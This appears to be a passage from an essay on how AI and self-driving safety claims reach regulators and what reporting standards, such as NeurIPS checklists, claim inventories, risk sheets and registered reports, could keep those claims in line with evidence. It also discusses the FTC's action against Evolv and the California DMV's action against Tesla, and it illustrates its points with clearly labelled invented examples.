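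### Research papers in AI policy

For language models, the law mostly refers to research in general terms. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols" that reflect "the state of the art", as Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it. This duty applies to models that pose a "systemic risk", a category for which the Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in training.

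Under this wording, somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and the obvious place to look is the research literature, though the wording doesn't endorse any particular paper. The phrase also sets a relative standard, so a developer could meet the duty by using the best available test for deception, even if that test is poor.

Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office treats peer-reviewed research as an input to its standards, and that the same is true of several policy texts, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They don't trace any particular safety claim from a paper to a clause in these texts, so their evidence shows that officials use research but not that officials have acted on an untested claim.

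Claims can also reach regulators indirectly, through the conference papers that companies cite in their system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Twelve companies also published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Officials who read these documents often can't check the claims in them. An index of how much developers disclose gave the industry an average score of 40 out of 100 in 2025. Governments can run their own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute did on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but parts of Anthropic's risk report remained redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

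The International AI Safety Report of 2026 summarises research and does not make rules. On the points that Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, it reports researchers' doubts about safety claims. It describes outside assessments of companies' safety frameworks as "limited and non-standardised", and warns that reliable testing before release has become harder.

Counting the preprints mentioned in policy documents would reveal little by itself. The count would not distinguish preprints that officials relied on from those they quoted as a warning, and it would treat NHTSA's description of RSS the same as an endorsement.

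### Borrowed words

The vocabulary of safety claims may also influence officials. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They meant that these groups use terms from safety engineering, the discipline applied to nuclear plants and aircraft, without the tests that give those terms their meaning.

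| Term | In safety engineering | In AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings, down to a tolerable level of risk | Whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities |
| Safety case | An argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting | A way to set targets, or a general argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe |
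| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output |

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly object that the steps are being done in the wrong order. In safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people. Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI, so companies choose their own. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to help set its target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target.

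Safety engineers also set numerical limits on failure. At the lowest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when it is needed, and at the highest, on 0.001% to 0.01%. If refusing harmful requests counted as protection, a model that refused 94% of them would fall within the lowest level.

To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is difficult when attackers search for prompts that defeat the safeguard.

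The argument is convincing as far as terminology goes. An official who knows safety cases from the nuclear industry could reasonably assume that an AI company's safety case meets a similar standard. NHTSA used the term's older meaning in its 2020 notice, where a safety case concerns "a given application in a given operating environment".

The evidence that borrowed terms have misled officials is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West write that these terms "can mislead" those managing risk in defence, and can lead them to approve systems with only "a veneer of safety", but they don't document such an approval. Their nearest example is Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group set up to work out how to evaluate language models. It tested the models' general capabilities instead of starting from established military safety practice. Officials therefore adopted the AI industry's approach to testing,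 but they may have had reasons unrelated to the borrowed terms.

Using the older vocabulary properly would help, but it isn't enough. IEEE's overview of its standard uses many of the traditional terms, such as "verification", "validation" and "acceptable risk", but the standard has no pass mark. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single use to write a safety case for. Khlaaf and Myers West propose assessing each use separately, which works for a model that helps run a power station but is harder for one that people ask about anything.

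### Acting before the evidence is in

The usual reply to such demands is that regulators can't always wait for conclusive tests. Some evidence only arrives once a system is in wide use, and if the harm is rare and irreversible, the first conclusive evidence may be a disaster. The Center for Auto Safety (2021), an American consumer group, urged NHTSA to act before self-driving cars were widely deployed and to stop being a "bystander".

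NHTSA had argued the opposite in a notice a few months earlier. It feared that premature rules could hold back a technology that might save many lives, or could even add new risks. It also doubted that a "precautionary" standard would be legal, because the law requires standards to be practicable and objective, and the agency didn't yet know enough to write one that was.

The case for early action supports restricting a system that might be dangerous, but not accepting a company's word that it is safe. A regulator can limit where a new vehicle drives without relying on its maker's claims. Approving the vehicle because it follows RSS would require believing that its assumptions hold on real roads. Restrictions can also lead to more crashes by delaying systems that prevent them.

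NHTSA had already acted early while collecting evidence. In 2020 it exempted a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro from some of its vehicle standards. The vehicle carries no people and has a top speed of 25 mph. In return, Nuro had to report crashes and send regular updates for as long as the vehicles were in use, and NHTSA could end the exemption if it didn't. In 2021 the agency required every company running automated cars to report crashes, but not mileage.

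## Which reporting standards could keep safety claims in line with evidence?

A strict standard would forbid authors from calling a method safe until someone had tested it under realistic conditions. Reviewers could apply it easily, but it would block much useful research.

### Why authors should be free to claim early

Researchers have to state a claim before anyone can test it. If a team builds a planner to prevent crashes, it should say so in its paper, because otherwise readers can't tell what the planner is for or how to test it. An early claim also leaves a record that readers can check later. Readers can tell that ARIA never ran the central test of its Safeguarded AI programme only because Dalrymple wrote down in 2024 what the programme was supposed to show.

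Researchers cannot yet test some safety claims. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If a rule had required such evidence, researchers could not have argued in any self-driving paper so far that their method could save lives. The most direct test of whether a language model's safeguard keeps people from building a biological weapon is to wait and see whether someone builds one. In such cases, researchers have to argue from indirect evidence, and it is better that they do so in public.

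Theory can also be useful before any experiment. Engineers could tell from the formula for a safe following distance that they needed to measure how fast the rear car responds and how hard both cars can brake. Because Mobileye had published its assumptions, Koopman and colleagues could work out where its guarantee might not hold.

Field testing is also expensive, and a university group of three people can't afford to run a fleet of cars. If only field-tested safety claims could be published, nearly all of them would come from companies, which have the most to gain from a good result.

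These are good reasons to publish untested claims, but they apply just as well if authors state that the claims are untested. The 275 million miles justify writing "could save lives" but not "saves lives". A standard can therefore permit almost any claim, as long as readers can tell what it is based on and what result would disprove it.

A reporting standard should be stricter about advice than about conjecture. A wrong conjecture can still be useful if another laboratory finds the error a year later, but someone may get hurt if a school or a driver relies on it in the meantime. Authors therefore need evidence that fits the intended use before they recommend that people use a system, but not before they recommend further tests.

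### The rule NeurIPS already has

NeurIPS already comes close to such a standard by requiring authors to complete the *Paper Checklist*, a questionnaire about their own paper. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Authors may include "aspirational goals as motivation" if they make clear that the paper doesn't attain them. Their claims should also reflect how far their results can be expected to generalise.

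The invented SafeLantern abstract breaks both rules. It opens with road deaths without making clear that the work hasn't prevented any, and it generalises from recorded scenes to real traffic.

An unrelated paper, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), includes the NeurIPS checklist with the organisers' instructions and its own answers. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review. Authors may answer "no" if they give a proper reason, for example that error bars would have taken too much computation. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

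This works better for some questions than for others. An author can admit to missing error bars without much embarrassment, but answering "no" to the question about claims means admitting that the abstract misdescribes the paper. An author who believed that would presumably rewrite the abstract. The authors who most need the question probably believe their claims are accurate and sincerely answer "yes".

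### Do checklists change papers?

There is little evidence on which reporting standards work, and most of it concerns how people fill in the forms. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) draws on the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Each checklist has 23 questions, partly modelled on those of NeurIPS, and authors knew that their answers would become public.

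Authors were much more likely to say they had described their experiments than to say they had discussed risks. Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of authors in the main track dismissed the question about potential risks. Of those who answered "no" and had to explain why, one in six left the space blank. Across all questions, about 45% of the explanations for a "no" were missing or no longer than ten words, and 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

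The word count is a crude measure, since "We trained no models" is a complete explanation in four words. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length, which would mainly lead authors to pad their answers. Their better evidence is that some authors who answered "yes" to the risk question pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details and did not discuss who else the work might affect.

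Jinnath and Zhao also summarise an earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues, who examined 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences. Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. Careful authors probably write better papers and can also answer "yes" to more questions, so this doesn't show that the checklist improved the papers. Some authors gave the same answer to every question.

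Neither study can measure a checklist's effect, because neither compares similar papers written with and without one. The nearest evidence is about style, where Rangarajan and Krishnan cite Hohmann and colleagues, who found that journals with enforced writing guidelines had steadier or improving readability over seventy years. But these journals may also differ from others in other ways, such as having more editors.

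Rangarajan and Krishnan want NeurIPS to try seven writing standards in 2027, including a limit on new acronyms and a minimum readability score. Each would have a success criterion to check a year later, such as a 30% fall in the median number of new acronyms per abstract. These criteria are a strength that most proposals lack. Rangarajan and Krishnan also counted sensational words, but none of the seven standards limits them. SafeLantern's abstract would probably do very well under these standards because it has short sentences and no acronyms.

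Software could reduce the work these checks require. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an assistant built on a language model that NeurIPS tried in 2024, and James and colleagues have used models to score how far a paper's claims go beyond its evidence. A program that shows an abstract's strongest claim next to the result meant to support it would at least save reviewers from having to search for that result.

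### Less access, weaker claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to add five questions for papers that make safety claims about the most capable general-purpose models. Authors who say they make such a claim would have to supply a *claim inventory* that lists each claim's scope, the materials needed to check it (such as prompts, scoring rules and the exact model version), who may see those materials, and any remaining uncertainty.

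The scope statement would have to state which version of the model the authors tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which other parts of the system were running, such as monitoring or human review. If authors left this vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited. Every number would also need a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty.

How much authors can claim then depends on who can check their evidence:

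| Tier | Who can check | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Anyone, because the authors release what is needed to rerun the test | Whatever the results support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Context only, and never that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release |

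Vishwarupe and colleagues call the last rule "right-scaling". Under this rule, a company that can't show anyone its tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons could still mention them in a paper, but it couldn't use them to argue that a release is safe. If the paper's main result depended on those tests, NeurIPS wouldn't accept it as an empirical safety paper.

An invented submission illustrates the system. Its first claim is that a model stays below a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, based on 2,400 secret prompts. A panel sees the prompts and finds the claim "adequately supported", with caveats. The program that scored the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample, and nobody had tested the model with an agent's tools or checked whether it recognised the test. The second claim is about refusals on public prompts,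 so anyone can rerun the test. The third, that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation of incidents, counts only as context.

The example also shows a weakness. An 8% error rate on 2,400 prompts is about 192 answers. If the model's result was far below the threshold, those errors hardly matter, but if it was close, they could reverse the conclusion. The authors hadn't worked out which, and the panel approved the claim anyway. (The inventory also states that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, so careful form-filling evidently has its limits.)

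The proposal mainly addresses claims that nobody can check, which are a serious problem in company research. It does less about claims that rest on the wrong measurement. The makers of a biased refusal test, for example, could publish every prompt and still qualify for the top tier.

The proposal also leaves out most of the papers discussed so far. It covers papers on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in EU law, or 10²⁶, the threshold in California's. Below that, it covers a paper only if it reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, or makes claims about such matters for a model meant for wide release. Papers on driving planners are excluded. There is no obvious reason to apply this limit to the parts of the proposal that take little effort, since a scope statement for SafeLantern would take ten minutes to write.

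Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the opening question takes minutes to answer and a full inventory takes several hours. Confidential review takes 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among five to seven people, so the pilot they propose for the second year would cover at most five papers. If 50 papers a year needed a full panel, the reviews would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours. They suggest letting a single reviewer handle secret but harmless material and dividing the rest among government AI safety institutes, university laboratories and evaluators such as METR.

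### The objections to disclosure

One objection is that companies can't release dangerous material. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the good point that companies wouldn't have to. Medical ethics boards already review patient data in private, and security teams study software flaws before the public hears of them.

Another objection to reporting standards is that a system in use differs from the system tested, so repeating the test proves little. Supporters rightly reply that a scope statement at least makes the difference visible, though readers still won't know how large it is.

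Critics might also worry that the panel will leak secrets or fall under the companies' influence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose access logs, three-year terms, and a ban on members judging the work of anyone they have written a paper with in the past five years. But their rules on who may join are inconsistent. In the main text they admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, while in an appendix they also admit staff of independent evaluators. The appendix requires only that no single AI developer provide most of the evaluator's money, so staff of an evaluator that got 40% of its budget from one company could join.

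The hardest objection is that AI companies can publish safety claims on their own websites instead of at NeurIPS, and stricter rules might encourage them to. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is itself informative. This answer is only partly convincing, because their main example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, where the claims appeared in company reports that a NeurIPS rule wouldn't have covered.

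### Checks at other times

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for company reports on tests of AI models, starting with chemistry and biology. Waymo's researchers and the IIHS team both cited RAVE, a checklist for crash-rate studies. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed risk sheets, on which authors explain how their paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

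Other proposals apply before a study starts or after it is published. In a *registered report*, before anyone has seen results, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study. Schaeffer and colleagues want machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques. Jackson and Scott want promises in papers to expire.

| Proposal | Failure it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
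| STREAM | A company reports a test score with too little detail to judge the test | Documentation, and care not to publish dangerous details |
| RAVE | A study compares crash rates that cover different kinds of crash or road | Detailed crash and mileage data |
| Risk sheets | Authors present general capability work as safety work | An extra form, and pressure to invent a safety benefit |
| Registered reports | Authors choose the measure or the claim after seeing the results | An extra round of review, and less freedom to change the plan |
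| Refutations track | A mistaken claim goes unanswered | Reviewers' time, spent after the claim has spread |
| Expiring claims | Nobody checks whether a promise came true | Years of tracking by authors and publishers |

STREAM fills part of the gap that the NeurIPS proposal leaves, and Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their inventory to fit with it. RAVE can't help when a company withholds its mileage. Two teams can follow RAVE and still get very different human crash rates, as happened for San Francisco, but readers can see which choices led to the difference.

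The risk sheets set off an argument online. One critic compared them to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in just before a deadline to get faculty approval. The critic quoted a sheet whose authors justified a paper on forecasting by saying it could help political leaders make decisions in a turbulent world. Researchers could draw a link to safety this abstract from almost any AI paper. The critic expected that if many conferences required the sheets, researchers with nothing to say about safety would discuss it anyway, which would increase safetywashing.

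A colleague of Hendrycks replied that authors already tell funders their work helps with safety, and can change the explanation for each audience. With a written sheet, everyone can criticize the same explanation, and capability researchers must either admit that their work is capability research or put a contorted argument on record. The colleague also worried about requiring sheets for every paper, and suggested requesting them only for papers presented as AI safety research or from authors who want safety funding.

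That restriction addresses much of the objection. The EMNLP checklists suggest the critic was right about forms that everyone fills in, since EMNLP authors so often dismissed the risk question. But a risk sheet mostly collects arguments, so it can expose a bad argument but can't replace a test.

Registered reports constrain a test more. SafeLantern would have to commit in advance to running, say, 1,000 simulated drives in dense traffic, counting crashes, and dropping the claim unless the new planner has fewer than the old one. It couldn't switch to impact speed afterwards if that looked better. The journal would publish the result either way, so there would be less incentive to switch.

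The format works well for testing an existing planner but badly for inventing one, because inventors change their design whenever something fails. It is also slow for this field. Reviewing papers for CoRL took roughly three months in 2026, and reviewing the plan first could add another three. Posting a dated plan before running the decisive test takes an afternoon and gives authors part of the benefit.

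Refutations are valuable. They showed, for example, that seven of nine image-classifier defences relied on a misleading effect. A dedicated conference track would give researchers a reason to do this work by letting them publish it. But later papers may keep citing the original without mentioning the refutation, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found in other sciences, so it would help if conferences linked to the refutation from the original paper's page. Researchers also need the original prompts and code to refute a claim, so a rule requiring papers to disclose them would help.

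Jackson and Scott suggest that reviewers and authors mark the sentences in a paper that make promises, such as "this robot will be useful for search and rescue". The authors would then have a fixed time, eight years in the example, to add a citation showing that the promise came true. Otherwise the publisher would delete the sentence or add one in which the authors say that it didn't.

Adding a sentence seems much better than deleting one, because deletion would also remove the evidence of the promise. Eight years is a long time in AI, and a promise SafeLantern made in 2026 would stand until 2034. The authors might have left research by then, or might cite a later paper that merely repeats the promise. Many AI papers are also preprints, with no publisher to enforce the deadline.

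Jackson and Scott also have two easier suggestions. Conferences could tell reviewers, in one line of the instructions, not to take hypothetical promises at face value. Journals could publish "outcome reviews", articles reporting which promises from a group of old papers came true.

### Safety wording in advertisements

Companies that sell products face a firmer rule, at least in the United States. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, took action against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-based security scanners were in more than 800 schools. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

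The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools and raised alarms over laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, a student reportedly got a seven-inch knife past one of them and stabbed another student with it. The FTC gives a "50% false alarm rate" after the school made the scanner more sensitive, but doesn't say whether that means half of alarms or half of scans.

A court approved Evolv's settlement on 5 December 2024. Under the order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may not make claims about its products' performance unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them "at the time such representation is made". Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. The order covers claims about testing and claims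 made through a product's name.

That timing rule is the strict standard from the start of this section, and it makes more sense here. A school that buys a scanner relies on it the same day, and the risk falls on children who never saw the advertisement. Evolv can also still research a better scanner and describe what it hopes to achieve, as long as it doesn't mislead.

The order also let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. It excluded schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or bought extra ones after using them for over 45 days, presumably because these schools had a chance to see how well the scanners worked. All five commissioners voted for the settlement, though Andrew Ferguson thought the cancellation right put the FTC "on the very edge of its authority". Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations,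 so no court ruled on whether its claims were false. The FTC doesn't appear to have published how many schools cancelled.

In the second case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, objected to Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that need a driver's constant attention. The DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that both terms were misleading, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

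The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV softened this, giving Tesla 60 days to either stop using the name "Autopilot" or confirm that its cars could operate without active monitoring by a human, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported that Tesla had kept its licences by no longer using the term "Autopilot" in its marketing in California. Tesla had earlier renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

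Tesla still disputes the ruling, saying that "not one single customer came forward" with a problem in what it called a consumer protection case. In a complaint dated 13 February, it sued the California DMV for labelling it a false advertiser (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). It wants the court to cancel the order, which it considers "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The suit appears to be undecided.

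Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV. Thousands of Californians wanted to sue together over the company's statement that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they couldn't for now because they hadn't shown that every buyer had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the statement was false. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

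Both regulators got the wording restricted, but slowly. Tesla began running the advertisements at issue in May 2021, nearly five years before it dropped the name. The DMV reported a change in marketing, which isn't evidence that drivers now pay more attention to the road.

Conferences could easily borrow two ideas from these cases. They could treat a name as a claim, and they could let authors who claim more than they have shown either change the wording or supply the evidence. Neither case makes research papers subject to advertising law, since the Evolv order covers one company's marketing and the DMV was acting against a business it licenses.

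### One sentence, rewritten six ways

SafeLantern's abstract ended with "Our results show that learned planners can now drive safely in dense traffic." The authors could replace this sentence with any of the following, depending on what they had done. All the details are invented.

| Kind of support | What the authors could write |
|---|---|
| Argument | "SafeLantern slows down near parked vans, which we expect to prevent collisions with hidden pedestrians. We have not tested this, and an increase in rear-end crashes could cancel the benefit." |
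| Proof | "If SafeLantern keeps our minimum gap, responds within half a second and can brake at 6 m/s², it will not hit a car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s² or less. We have not checked how often real roads allow this." |
| Benchmark | "On 6,000 recorded scenes, our planned paths overlapped another road user in 12, against 18 for the best earlier method, a difference that could be chance." |
| Simulation | "In 1,000 simulated drives through dense traffic, SafeLantern crashed in 30 and the best earlier method in 50 (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points)." |
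| Field trial | "SafeLantern drove 20,000 miles in one city without a crash, and its safety driver took over 14 times. The trial was too short to estimate a crash rate." |
| Deployment record with a comparison group | "Cars with SafeLantern had 78 reportable crashes in 92 million miles, against 118 for identical cars with our previous planner on the same streets." |

The benchmark version is more cautious than the one suggested when SafeLantern first appeared, because 12 failures against 18 is weak evidence even about recorded scenes. If the two planners were equally good and failed in different scenes, each of the 30 failures would be equally likely to come from either planner, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 18 would occur about 36% of the time.

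The description of the field trial needs its second sentence for a similar reason. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had about four reportable crashes per million miles, so they would have had 0.08 crashes on average in the trial's 20,000 miles. A planner several times more dangerous than a human driver would probably also have finished the trial without a crash.

Language-model papers can also report test results and their limits in place of broad safety claims. "Our training makes the model safe against misuse" could become "The model refused 188 of 200 harmful prompts (94%, 95% confidence interval roughly 90% to 97%) when we tried each prompt once. We did not test repeated attempts or count refusals of harmless requests." The longer version gives readers details they would otherwise have to search the paper for.

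Even the deployment record wouldn't justify the name "SafeLantern." A third fewer crashes than the previous planner is a real gain, but the name leaves out that comparison. The authors could call the planner Lantern and report the gain in a sentence.
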